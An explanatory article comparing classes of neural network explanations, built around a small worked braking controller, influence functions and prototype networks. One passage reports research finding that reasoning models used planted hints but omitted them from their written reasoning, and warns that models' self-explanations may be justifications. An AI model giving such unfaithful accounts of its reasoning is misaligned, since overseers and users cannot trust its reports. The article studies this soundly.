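# Ranking neural network explanations by explanatory power: examples, attributions, hidden semantics and logic rules

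## The four classes of explanation and where the ranking comes from

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that tries to give people the reasons for AI systems' outputs. Much of the work concerns neural networks, which are used in modern image recognition, machine translation and chatbots, because their outputs are especially hard to explain. Neural networks have no handwritten rules that could explain an output, unlike older programs such as MYCIN, a 1970s research system for diagnosing blood infections, which could list the rules behind a given diagnosis.

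In *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) sorted explanations of neural networks into four classes and ranked them by what they call explanatory power, which is roughly how much of the reason an explanation states outright rather than leaving the reader to work out. Examples, which are similar cases from the training data, rank lowest. Attribution, which scores how much each input feature mattered, ranks above them, followed by hidden semantics, which gives meanings to components inside the network. Logic rules, which are written in if-then form, rank highest. The final version of the survey appeared in an IEEE journal in 2021.

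### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network turns a list of numbers into one or more output numbers through layers of small calculating units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning for *Nature*, name the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), as the most popular choice of function. It leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Units that are neither inputs nor outputs are called hidden units.

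Take an invented controller that decides whether a vehicle should brake. It has four yes/no inputs, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- x1: the camera sees an obstacle
- x2: the radar sees an obstacle
- x3: someone has pressed the emergency button
- x4: maintenance mode is on

It has two hidden units and a score:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x3 − x4)

s = 2·h1 + 2·h2 − 1

The controller brakes when the score s is above 0. In h1, the camera and the radar each have weight 1, the other two inputs have weight 0, and the bias is −1. In h2, the button has weight 1 and maintenance mode has weight −1. In the score, each hidden unit has weight 2 and the bias is −1. Thirteen numbers, including the zeros, define the whole network.

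Even a controller this small needs hidden units, because no single weighted sum of the four inputs could make the same decisions. The controller brakes on (1,1,0,1) and (0,0,1,0) but not on (1,0,1,1) or (0,1,0,0). Each pair adds up, position by position, to (1,1,1,1), so any weighted sum gives the two pairs the same total. It therefore cannot put both members of the first pair above a threshold and both members of the second below it.

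Suppose the camera and the radar both detect an obstacle, nobody has pressed the button and maintenance mode is off. The input is (1,1,0,0). Then h1 = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and h2 = ReLU(0 − 0) = 0, so s = 2·1 + 2·0 − 1 = 1. Since s is above 0, the vehicle brakes.

The line of arithmetic is in one sense a full answer to why the controller braked, since it leaves nothing out, but it is not what a passenger or an accident investigator would be asking for. The controller has only sixteen possible inputs, seven of which make it brake, so a patient reader can work out a reason from the arithmetic in a few minutes, which isn't possible for networks in real use.

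### Why a network's decision does not explain itself

A person picked the controller's weights, but a real network's weights come from training, which LeCun and colleagues describe as turning a very large number of knobs. The training program shows the network a few labelled examples and measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. For each weight, it computes whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the error, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with batch after batch until the average error stops falling, without anyone deciding what a particular hidden unit is for.

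In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts generative AI with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets him tip the driver because a human programmed that feature. Generative AI systems, in a phrase he borrows from a colleague, are "grown more than they are built", and inside them are matrices of billions of numbers.

The output doesn't explain the network's answer either. LeCun and colleagues print the scores that one image network gave to a photograph of a Samoyed, a white wolf-like dog: 16 for Samoyed, 5.7 for papillon, 2.7 for Pomeranian, and so on down to 0.4 for white wolf. These scores show the network's answer and its lead over the runner-up, but not whether the ears, the fur or the lawn behind the dog made the difference.

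Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Explaining Explanations* that revealing all of a neural network's parameters and operations would explain it completely. By their count, ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. Checking one operation per second without a break would take more than three hundred years per picture. Gilpin and colleagues therefore see the tension between giving a complete description and giving one that a human can follow as central to the field.

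Looking at the hidden units one at a time does not avoid this problem. In the controller, h1 depends on two inputs and h2 on the other two. In an ordinary large network, each unit connects to thousands of others, and according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), most units seem to perform many distinct functions at once.

A network may reach a correct answer by a mechanism nothing like a human's reason for the same answer, so we can't explain the answer by assuming the network reasons as a person would. Zhang and colleagues cite two findings against that assumption. Researchers have changed a network's answer by altering an image in ways no human eye can detect, and they have produced pictures resembling white noise that networks recognise as particular objects with 99.99% confidence.

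Zhang and colleagues say explanations are needed in three areas. The first is systems where an error could kill people or lose a great deal of money. The second is legal and ethical demands, such as the European right to contest an automated decision. The third is science, where a network that outperforms older models has presumably learned something worth knowing. For high-stakes systems, they say interpretability makes failures easier to detect and helps engineers find the cause, but does not make the network itself more reliable.

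### What counts as an explanation

The survey defines interpretability as "the ability to provide explanations in understandable terms to a human", building on an earlier definition by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. Zhang and colleagues then explain what they mean by "explanations" and "understandable terms".

Ideally, an explanation is an if-then rule or can be converted into one. People seldom insist on the full rule, though, and often accept key elements from which they can construct one. Understandable terms come from knowledge of the task or from common knowledge. For an image network, they are patches of the picture or concepts such as colours, textures and objects, rather than single pixels. For a language network, they are words rather than the strings of numbers that represent words inside the network. In genomics, they are motifs, short patterns that biologists already work with.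 For the braking controller, "the radar sees an obstacle" is already an understandable term.

This definition allows explanations to be very long. Zhang and colleagues say that the source code of the Linux operating system is interpretable, though it might overwhelm a developer, and so is a very deep decision tree (a branching series of tests on the input that ends in an answer). Both qualify even though nobody could run them in their head.

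Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, take a stricter view, treating the user's available time and expertise as dimensions of interpretability. Someone facing an imminent disaster needs a simple explanation, while a loan officer has time for a longer and more exhaustive one. This matters for a brake because an operator in the cab might have only a second or two to read an explanation, while an engineer reviewing a log has all afternoon. Zhang and colleagues partly concede this near the end of their survey, warning that rules which grow too complex "will not be useful in practice".

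The definition is strict about form, however. It makes the if-then rule the ideal before any explanations are compared, so it is not very surprising that rules later rank highest.

### The lists that came before

The ranking was partly a reply to earlier surveys, which in the view of Zhang and colleagues mostly enumerated methods without a clear taxonomy.

Guidotti and colleagues had classified the literature by the problem each paper tackled, the type of model it explained, the type of data, and the "explanator", their term for the device that explains the model. They recognised eight explanators: decision trees, decision rules, feature importance, saliency masks (which highlight the decisive parts of an image or text), sensitivity analysis, partial dependence plots (which chart the output against a few inputs), prototype selection and neuron activation.

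Zhang and colleagues object that this list mixes explanations with procedures for producing them. A decision tree or a saliency mask is an explanation that a reader can look at. Sensitivity analysis is a procedure that produces an explanation by varying the input and observing the output. They also complain that the list doesn't show how its items relate to one another, such as what a decision tree has to do with feature importance.

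The older survey's master table supports them. It lists LIME under feature importance, Grad-CAM under saliency masks and integrated gradients under sensitivity analysis. Yet all three methods score parts of the input by how much they mattered to the output, and Zhang and colleagues put all three under attribution (Grad-CAM in a variant form). But Guidotti and colleagues intended their eight-item list to help researchers find papers relevant to a given problem and model, and a fine-grained index is good for that. They also covered many models besides neural networks. They noted that trees and rules are among the easiest explanations for people to understand, but they did not rank explanations on that basis.

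Gilpin and colleagues had sorted methods by which aspect of the network they explain. Explanations of processing account for why a particular input led to a particular output, like tracing the run of a program. Explanations of representation describe what information the network holds, like describing the program's data structures. A third group covers networks designed to explain themselves.

The objection here is that linear proxies and extracted rules are both classed as "proxy methods". A linear proxy is a weighted sum that imitates the network near one input, while a set of extracted rules usually imitates the network everywhere. A reader also learns something quite different from a list of coefficients than from a list of rules. The objection is a little unfair, because Gilpin and colleagues give rule extraction its own row. But its main point holds, because that row sits in the same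 column as linear proxies and saliency maps, and nothing marks which of them explains a single decision and which explains the network.

### Three dimensions, one of them a ranking

Zhang and colleagues separate three questions that the earlier lists had combined. One is whether the method changes the network. Passive methods explain a network that has already been trained, while active methods change the network's design or training. Active methods most commonly add a penalty to the training objective, such as one that favours networks a small decision tree can imitate. Most existing methods are passive because people can apply them to networks they already have, but passive methods offer no easy way to bring in expert knowledge of the task.

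Explanations also differ in how much of the network's behaviour they cover. A local explanation covers one decision, and a global one covers the network as a whole. Earlier authors mostly treated this as a two-way split, but Zhang and colleagues treat it as a scale with a semi-local region in the middle. For the controller, a local explanation would cover only the input (1,1,0,0), a semi-local one might cover the eight inputs in which maintenance mode is off, and a global one would cover all sixteen inputs.

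The remaining dimension is the type of explanation, and this is where the ranking lives. The survey illustrates each type with a small case.

Explanation by example has the least explanatory power. When a network labels a photograph as a fish, the explanation consists of the training images whose removal from the training set would weaken that prediction most.

Attribution assigns credit or blame to the input features. In the survey's example, a network labels a picture as a junco, a small bird. The explanation is a map of how much each pixel contributed to that label.

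A hidden-semantics explanation describes what a unit or layer inside the network responds to. The example here is an active method that adds a term to the training objective. The term pushes each filter in the later layers (a filter is a hidden unit that scans the whole image for one pattern) either to respond to one consistent pattern or to stay inactive. One of the resulting filters responds to animal heads.

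Logic rules consist of conditions and a result. A local rule in the survey's table has the form "this input belongs to its class because features x1 and x4 are present and x3 and x5 are absent." A global explanation is a set of if-then statements that together approximate the network. Decision trees also belong here because each path from the root to a leaf can be written as a rule.

Separating type from coverage makes some methods easier to classify. One method in the survey measures how sensitive the answer "zebra" is to the presence of stripes across many pictures. Another survey had treated this as a different type of explanation from a saliency map, but Zhang and colleagues classify both as attribution, differing only in coverage. The grid also shows gaps. At the time of the survey, for example, nobody had built a method specifically to explain what a hidden unit does on one particular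 input, although many attribution methods would be easy to adapt for this.

Zhang and colleagues ranked the four types by looking at the explanations that existing methods produce and judging how explicit each kind was. They ran no experiment in which people used the different kinds, and they had no common scale to measure them on. They write in the same survey that interpretability "can hardly be compared between different types of explanations", and most of the measures they review apply to only one type. Researchers count the rules in a rule set or measure the depth of a tree. For a hidden unit, they check how well its activity matches a labelled concept, and for a saliency map, they cover the highlighted patches and see how far the network's performance drops. The results of these tests can't be used to rank a saliency map against a rule. The ranking is a considered judgment by people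 who had read the literature closely, and it needs to be tested.

All four types of explanation can be applied to the braking controller's decision to brake on (1,1,0,0). An explanation by example would provide another input for comparison, and an attribution would give a score for each of x1 to x4. Hidden semantics would have to specify what h1 and h2 stand for. A logic rule would have to state the conditions under which the controller brakes.

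## What explanatory power means in the ranking

Zhang and colleagues rank logic rules first because a reader does not have to interpret them any further. A saliency map is only a mask over the input, so the viewer has to supply the explanation, usually without noticing. For example, someone who sees the mask highlight a bird's beak thinks "the network answered junco because of the beak". Zhang and colleagues write that, strictly speaking, implicit explanations of this sort "are not complete explanations".

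They call examples the most implicit kind of explanation but do not explain why. Presumably it is because the reader has to notice how two cases are alike and then guess which similarities mattered to the network.

The braking controller shows how much an explanation can leave for the reader to work out. Its score s is −1 when all four inputs are off and 1 on the input (1,1,0,0), a rise of 2. An attribution method that divides this rise among the inputs and treats the two sensors alike gives the camera and the radar 1 each, and the button and maintenance mode 0. It would give the same four numbers for a second controller whose score rises from −1 to 1 as soon as either sensor sees an obstacle. A reader therefore cannot tell from the numbers whether the vehicle needed both sensors or only one. The rule "if the camera and the radar both see an obstacle, brake" makes it clear that the vehicle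 needed both.

Methods in the top class do not always provide this clarity, though. One method that the survey classifies under rules attaches a gate to every channel of an image network (a channel carries the output of one filter) and looks for a small set of open gates that leaves the prediction unchanged. It produces a list of critical channels, which Zhang and colleagues themselves describe as "more of an activation pattern than a real explanation".

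The case for the order of the two middle classes, attribution and hidden semantics, is weaker. In their closing discussion, Zhang and colleagues remark that hidden semantics explains only part of a network, and that attribution suits single inputs but gives little overall understanding. Both remarks are about how much an explanation covers, which they treat as a separate dimension. They offer no measure of explicitness, and they concede that the usual metrics for rules mostly measure how efficiently a person can understand them.

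### Clear explanations can be wrong about the network

Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, distinguish two properties that people tend to conflate under the word "explanatory". Explicitness is how far the intended user can understand an explanation as it stands, so the same output can be clear to a developer but useless to a driver. Faithfulness is how similar the explanation's logic is to the model's. They reserve "transparent" for explanations that are both explicit and faithful.

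They then chart six ways of producing explanations on these two axes. Models that people can read directly, such as small decision trees, score high on both. Tools that fit a separate tree or rule set to a trained black box are very explicit but generally not faithful. Visualisations such as saliency maps score low on both. Prototypes are no more faithful than visualisations, but ordinary users find them easier to understand. Rosenfeld and Richardson offer the chart only as a guideline, since methods within each group vary a lot.

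Even as a guideline, it differs from the ranking in two places. Rules extracted from a trained network belong to the strongest class in the survey, but here they have a serious weakness. Examples also count as more explicit than saliency maps, which reverses the bottom of the ranking. This happens because Zhang and colleagues judge explicitness by how much an explanation leaves unsaid, while Rosenfeld and Richardson judge it by whether the user understands the explanation. For example, a photograph of a similar dog leaves nearly everything unsaid, but most people still feel they have understood.

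The controller has an explanation in each corner of such a chart where one quality is high and the other is low. Its thirteen numbers are perfectly faithful but hardly explicit. The rule "brake if the camera and the radar both see an obstacle; otherwise do not brake" is in the opposite corner. Anyone can understand it, but it gives the wrong answer on 3 of the 16 inputs. In those three, someone presses the emergency button, maintenance mode is off and the sensors do not both see an obstacle, so a reader who trusted the rule would wrongly conclude that the emergency button does nothing.

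Rosenfeld and Richardson describe a similar result in work by Nicholas Frosst, where a deep network helped to train a decision tree. The tree was explicit but less accurate than the network, so it must disagree with the network on some inputs and cannot explain the network's decisions on every input.

It is hard to tell whether an explanation is unfaithful just by looking at it. If a saliency map highlights the lawn instead of the dog, either the network relied on the lawn or the method that drew the map went wrong. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, considers the four combinations of a sound or flawed network with a sound or flawed method. A person who judges by what looks plausible reaches the right conclusion in only one of them.

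More faithfulness usually costs some simplicity. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, take over a formulation that makes this a minimisation problem: choose the explanation with the smallest weighted sum of its discrepancy from the model and its size. For the controller, let the discrepancy be the number of inputs that a rule gets wrong and the size be the number of conditions in it:

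cost = wrong inputs + λ × conditions

The weight λ is the penalty for each extra condition. The complete rule is "brake if the camera and the radar both see an obstacle, or if someone has pressed the button and maintenance mode is off; otherwise do not brake". It has four conditions and makes no errors, so its total penalty is 4λ. The short rule without the button has two conditions and makes three errors, so its total penalty is 3 + 2λ. The short rule has the lower penalty once λ exceeds 1.5, when each condition counts for more than one and a half errors. Such a high λ seems unsuitable for a brake but might be fine for a film recommendation.

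### Explanations that a model writes about itself

Language models make the gap between the two properties much wider. A chatbot asked why it gave an answer will produce a fluent paragraph of reasons. By the survey's criterion this text should rank near the top, because it states the reasons outright in words the reader already knows, and the user can even ask for them in if-then form. Yet free text fits none of the four classes, and Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, lists it among the forms of explanation that the survey leaves out.

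Dembinsky and colleagues give natural-language explanations a separate class. The class includes text that a model generates along with its answer and text that a language model writes afterwards about another network. They leave out templates that only put existing results, such as attribution scores, into words. In those cases, they suggest evaluating the scores themselves.

Systems that predate chatbots show why such text can be wrong. *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2023) describes a 2016 system by Hendricks and colleagues that trained a text generator alongside an image classifier. The generator received the classifier's intermediate features and its prediction, and its training favoured sentences that set the predicted class apart from other classes. A sentence can do that well by naming a feature typical of the class, whether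 or not the classifier used it. A later system for self-driving cars generated its sentences from the steering network's attention maps, which ties the text to the computation, though Schwalbe and Finzel judge the tie to be weak.

Rosenfeld and Richardson call an explanation a justification if it argues that a decision was right without any information about how the model made it. A model's account of its own decision may be a justification, and readers can't tell from its fluency whether it is. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic planted hints in questions they gave to models that write out their reasoning before answering. They found that the models often used a hint to reach the answer but left it out of the written reasoning.

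Dembinsky and colleagues, who last searched the literature at the start of 2025, sorted the published metrics for evaluating explanations into 41 groups. Researchers had directly applied only two of these groups to natural-language explanations. One of the two checks whether similar inputs receive similar explanations, so a model that gave the same false explanation every time would pass.

Suppose the braking controller had a text generator attached, and after braking on (1,1,0,0) it produced the sentence "the vehicle brakes whenever the camera sees an obstacle." The camera did see an obstacle and the vehicle did brake, so a passenger would have no reason to doubt the explanation. But the camera sees an obstacle in eight of the possible inputs, and the vehicle brakes on only five of them. On the other three, the radar does not see an obstacle and the vehicle does not brake.

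### What philosophers mean by explanatory power

The survey's ideal of an if-then rule has a well-known precedent in Carl Hempel's view that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the conditions of the case. Schuster and Boge give the standard example of deducing the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and some trigonometry. Similarly, one can deduce the controller's decision from a rule and an input. On Hempel's account, rules rank highest almost by definition, because they are the only one of the four classes that already has the form a deduction needs.

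The standard objections to Hempel also apply here. One can deduce a flagpole's height from its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. Likewise, one can deduce from the fact that the vehicle did not brake that the two sensors did not both see an obstacle, but this fact does not explain why they didn't. A deduction can also include irrelevant conditions. The decision to brake follows from the true rule "If the camera and the radar both see an obstacle and maintenance mode is off, brake", even though maintenance mode is irrelevant to the decision.

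Erasmus and colleagues, whom Schuster and Boge discuss, apply Hempel's account directly to networks. They argue that a network's configuration can serve as the law and its input as the condition. Every network would then already be explainable by its own arithmetic. Schuster and Boge doubt that a configuration is a law, and add that this account has little to do with what people in the field do.

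James Woodward's account instead judges an explanation by how many questions it lets a person answer about what would have happened if things had been different. This fits counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change for the output to change. Schuster and Boge note that the answers carry causal information only where one can associate them with interventions. This is easy with the controller, because an engineer can cover the radar and watch what the vehicle does.

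A mechanistic account of explanation would change the order, placing hidden semantics above rules fitted only to a network's inputs and outputs. On this account, an explanation has to reveal a system's parts, what each part does and how they work together. However accurate such rules are, they reveal none of this, much of which a correct description of the hidden units would provide.

*Dissecting Explanatory Power* (Ylikoski and Kuorikoski, 2010) argues that the phrase "explanatory power" covers five things: how well an explanation holds up when background conditions change, how precisely it specifies what it explains, how accurate it is, how well it fits with other knowledge, and how easily people can grasp it. These can conflict. The short rule for the controller is easier to grasp than the complete one but less accurate, and the phrase alone does not determine which rule has more explanatory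 power.

Pragmatists go further and deny that any explanation is best in every context. Rosenfeld and Richardson describe a network that scores how similar two pictures are. Few people could follow how it arrives at the score, but seeing both pictures may be all the explanation a user needs, even though examples are the weakest class in the ranking. Schuster and Boge arrive at pluralism, the view that different techniques can explain the same thing and that which is preferable depends on the context.

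### Counting the inputs that an explanation settles

Woodward's idea lets us assess explanations of the controller by counting, since each of the sixteen inputs is a what-if question. An explanation *settles* an input if a reader can work out from it, without guessing, whether the vehicle brakes on that input. The reader may use only what the explanation states and the decision being explained, here the braking on (1,1,0,0). Some settled answers may be wrong, so the count needs a second column for correctness.

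| Explanation of the braking on (1,1,0,0) | Inputs settled | Settled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, measured from the all-off input | 2 | 2 |
| Example: the vehicle also brakes on (1,1,0,1) | 2 | 2 |
| Meanings of both hidden units | 3 | 3 |
| Rule: if both sensors see an obstacle, brake | 4 | 4 |
| Sentence: the vehicle brakes whenever the camera sees an obstacle | 8 | 5 |
| Rule: brake if both sensors see an obstacle; otherwise do not | 16 | 13 |
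| The complete rule, with the button and maintenance mode | 16 | 16 |

Like the example, the scores let a reader work out the output for one input besides the original. They add up to the rise of 2 in s, so a reader who knows that s is now 1 can work out that it was −1 with everything off, where the vehicle does not brake.

The hidden unit h1 is on when both sensors detect an obstacle, and h2 is on when someone has pressed the button and maintenance mode is off. If the reader also knows that the decision depends only on these two units, they can infer that all three inputs with h1 on and h2 off, including (1,1,0,0), have the same outcome. With the weights and bias of the final score as well, they could work out the outcome for all sixteen inputs.

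The first four rows nearly reproduce the ranking, with a tie at the bottom. Irrelevant conditions also lower the count. For example, adding "and maintenance mode is off" to the rule in the fourth row cuts the count from four inputs to two.

But this order reverses when the examples cover more of the controller's behaviour than the rule does. A list of all sixteen inputs with their outcomes contains only examples, yet it gives the outcome for every input. A rule that spells out all four conditions (both sensors detect an obstacle, nobody has pressed the button, maintenance mode is off) gives the outcome only for the input it came from.

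That is why a difference in coverage can look like a difference in type. Zhang and colleagues separate the two in principle, but the methods they review are unevenly distributed. Their overview has about a dozen methods that extract rules for a whole trained network and only four that produce a rule for a single input, while attribution is usually local. Comparing a typical rule set with a typical saliency map therefore changes both type and coverage, and part of the rule set's apparent strength comes from its being global. A fair comparison has to hold coverage fixed, as the first four rows of the table roughly do, and in those rows the rule still leads, but only by a little.

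The count has two limits. The controller's bare arithmetic gets a perfect score, and nobody can tabulate every input and output of a network of realistic size. Even a network that takes black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels has 2^784 possible inputs, a number with 237 digits, so researchers have to estimate agreement on a sample.

The ranking can also be read in terms of the kind of inference the reader has to make. People generalise from examples (induction), guess at the reason that would best account for attribution scores (abduction), and deduce from rules (deduction). On this reading, rules do better when guessing isn't allowed because only deduction guarantees its conclusion. Induction and abduction are still useful, since people rely on them constantly and often get them right. Hidden semantics doesn't fit this scheme at all, which suggests it may be a different sort of thing from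 the other three.

### Taxonomies without an order

Søgaard makes that complaint. He argues that the survey's list mixes forms of explanation, such as examples and rules, with hidden units, which are parts of the model that one might want to explain. Attribution scores derived from hidden units, for instance, belong to two of the survey's classes. His own taxonomy doesn't use the form of the explanation. It sorts methods by whether they are local or global and by whether they run the network forwards, from input to output, or backwards.

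Schwalbe and Finzel make a similar separation after reviewing more than 70 surveys for terms. They use separate headings for the object of an explanation (such as the model's processing or its inner representations), the type of output, and whether the explanation is local or global. They list examples, prototypes, feature importance and rules as output types, without ranking them. The scheme is meant to help people choose a method that meets the requirements of a particular use, which differ between uses.

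In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) looked at eleven papers and often found the same method under different headings. LIME, which fits a simple model around a single input, is classed as a surrogate model in one paper, as simplification in another and as feature importance in a third. Four of the papers treat "local explanation" as a separate type alongside "visual explanation" and "feature relevance", even though LIME plausibly fits every category at that level.

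Counterfactual explanations are the most awkward to rank. Zhang and colleagues group them with local rules, in their strongest class, while Dembinsky and colleagues count them as examples, the class Zhang and colleagues rank last. An explanation such as "if the radar had detected nothing, the vehicle would not have braked" could therefore rank first or last depending on which survey's classification one uses, so we can't learn much about the explanation from its rank.

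Speith would let a method belong to several categories and choose between the categories according to the audience. He thinks most people can quickly understand examples and importance scores, while surrogate models, including extracted trees and rules, suit readers with a solid background in machine learning. Text takes time to read, which is a disadvantage when someone has to decide quickly. On this view, the operator in the cab and the engineer with the log would want different types of explanation. The only property Speith suggests grading methods by is their fidelity to the model, because it matters more as the stakes rise.

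Dembinsky and colleagues replace the ranking of types with tests of individual explanations. They use five overlapping types and seven qualities, including brevity, plausibility to humans, stability and fidelity. They count 15 of the 41 groups of metrics that apply to every type or could be adapted to, so more metrics can be shared across types than the 2021 survey allowed for. Much of this sharing is still untried, since researchers rarely use a metric on more than one or two types. They recommend that practitioners who are unsure what to test check fidelity, as the most critical property for trustworthiness, and brevity, as often the most practical one for making an explanation accessible.

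## Explanation by examples and prototypes

Some methods explain an output by showing the training example that the network represents most similarly to the input. Others show the training examples that they estimate the output depended on. Prototype networks compare the input with stored cases as part of making the decision.

### Looking up the nearest case

A network's hidden values for an input can serve as coordinates. A retrieval program runs every training input and the new input through the network, records their hidden values, and shows the user the training inputs whose values are closest to those of the new input. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019), a survey of such methods, calls a network and the retrieval system that explains it "twins".

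Comparing raw inputs would work less well. Four inputs differ from (1,1,0,0) in a single position, and on two of them, (1,0,0,0) and (0,1,0,0), the controller does not brake. The hidden layer separates these two from (1,1,0,0), where h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, because h1 drops to 0 when only one sensor sees an obstacle. On (1,1,0,1), h1 is still 1 and h2 = ReLU(0 − 1) = 0, so this input has the same hidden values as (1,1,0,0) and must lead to the same decision.

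A user who sees (1,1,0,1) as the explanation knows the output for only 2 of the 16 inputs, but can guess that maintenance mode made no difference. The pair doesn't show that the vehicle needed both sensors, because a controller that braked whenever the camera detected an obstacle, or one that always braked, would also brake on both inputs. Such gaps are consistent with Zhang and colleagues ranking examples last.

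Counterexamples, which are also allowed in this class, would supply the missing information. If the user also sees that the vehicle does not brake on (1,0,0,0) or (0,1,0,0), they can tell that both detections were necessary, at least with the button and maintenance mode off. Such cases are easy to find among sixteen inputs, but a photo archive rarely contains two pictures that differ in only one feature.

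### Estimating what a training example contributed

A near neighbour shows which inputs the network treats alike, but not which training examples made it do so. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a prediction would change if a given example had been missing from the training data. Removing the example and retraining would give the answer, but doing this for every example could mean training the network thousands or millions of times. They adapted the influence function, a tool from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s, which estimates the answer without retraining:

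I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here z is the training example, t is the test input with its correct label, and L is the loss, the error measure that training reduces. Removing z changes the loss on t by roughly −I/n, where n is the number of training examples.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇L(z) measures how fast the loss on the training example z rises as each weight increases. It is close to zero if the network already fits the example well. The Hessian H contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which measure how sharply that loss curves as the weights move. Its inverse converts the gradient into the movement of the weights when z is removed. This movement is very small in directions where the other examples make the loss curve sharply. Finally, ∇L(t) converts the movement into a change in the loss on the test input t.

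An invented model has a single weight θ and predicts the same stopping distance for every vehicle. Its four training examples are distances of 10, 12, 14 and 24 metres, and its loss is half the squared error, so training gives the average, θ = 15. An engineer wants to know how much the 24-metre example harms the prediction for a test vehicle that stops in 10 metres. The test gradient is 15 − 10 = 5, the training gradient is 15 − 24 = −9, and the curvature is 1. The influence is therefore I = −5 × 1 × (−9) = 45, so removing the example should change the loss by about −45/4 = −11.25. Retraining without it gives θ = 12 and lowers the loss from 12.5 to 2, a change of −10.5. The estimate is slightly off because the formula treats the removal as a very small change.

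The Hessian is the hard part for a real network, because with 50 million weights it would have 2.5 quadrillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by using only its products with vectors, which takes much less computation, and they approximate its inverse step by step.

The most influential training examples are not always the most similar ones. Koh and Liang trained a simple model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found a training image, correctly labelled 7, that made the model less confident that a test image was a 7. They also retrained the last layer of an image network on 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish. Some of the training images that most helped it recognise a particular fish were of dogs. Such examples may be useful to an engineer, but they do little to explain to a user why the network answered "fish".

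### Influence estimates in deep networks

Koh and Liang checked their estimates by retraining a small image network with 2,616 weights after removing each of the 100 most influential training examples in turn. The correlation between the estimated and actual changes in loss was 0.86.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the comparison on larger networks. For each network they picked a test image, took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on it, and briefly retrained the network without each one in turn. The table shows the correlations for the test image with the highest loss. MNIST contains handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs. The networks towards the bottom of the table are deeper.

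| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, as in Koh and Liang | 0.95 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| ResNet50 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

The correlation was often higher when the test image was the one with the highest loss. For LeNet on MNIST, it fell from 0.83 with that image to 0.28 with an image of median loss. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 for both of the random test images they tried.

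The formula assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training has reached its minimum. Deep networks generally meet neither condition. Basu and colleagues also found that the loss curved more sharply as networks got deeper, which makes the formula's approximation worse. In a small network trained on flower measurements, widening the hidden layers from 8 units to 50 lowered the rank correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. In another network, leaving out the usual penalty on large weights lowered it from 0.97 to 0.51.

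Influence functions may appear fragile partly because of how they were tested. When Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet network for two more passes without removing any photographs, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph out of 1.2 million. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the validation procedures and concluded that they may cause the observed fragility.

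Juhan Bae and colleagues had argued in 2022 that in deep networks the formula instead estimates how the network would change if it had to forget an example while staying close to its current weights and outputs. The estimates did much better when measured against that change. But this defence gives up part of the original claim, because there is still no reliable way to tell what network different data would have produced.

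Other methods avoid the Hessian. Representer point selection, which Zhang and colleagues also cover, writes the network's score for a class as a weighted sum over the training examples. The sign of each weight shows whether similarity to that example raised or lowered the score. Another method saves copies of the network during training and tracks how the loss on the test input changed between them. Basu and colleagues say that both work well for interpreting deep networks, although they can't replace retraining as influence functions are meant to.

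Influential examples don't help explain a prediction if the list of them is unstable. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) shows for a simple network that small changes to the test input alter the influence scores more as the number of input features grows, and photographs have a great many features.

### Networks that decide by comparison

A prototype network decides by comparing the input with learned cases, so there is no need to reconstruct afterwards what mattered. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes one for handwritten digits. An encoder compresses each image into 40 numbers. The network then computes the squared distance from these numbers to each of 15 prototypes, which are also lists of 40 numbers. Each digit's score is a weighted sum of these distances. A decoder can turn any prototype into a picture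 for the user.

Training minimises a loss with four terms:

total loss = E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

E penalises wrong classifications, and R penalises poor reconstruction of images by the decoder. R₁ is the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest encoded training image, so reducing it makes every prototype resemble a real case. R₂ is the average squared distance from each encoded training image to its nearest prototype, so reducing it leaves no image far from all the prototypes. The three λs weight the terms, and Li and colleagues set each to 0.05. The network classified 99.22% of the test digits correctly, against 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar size.

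The braking controller can also work this way, with three stored cases. The vehicle brakes on (1,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,0), whose hidden values are (1,0) and (0,1), and does not brake on (0,0,0,0), whose hidden values are (0,0). Giving each new input the decision of the stored case with the nearest hidden values reproduces the controller's decisions on all sixteen inputs.

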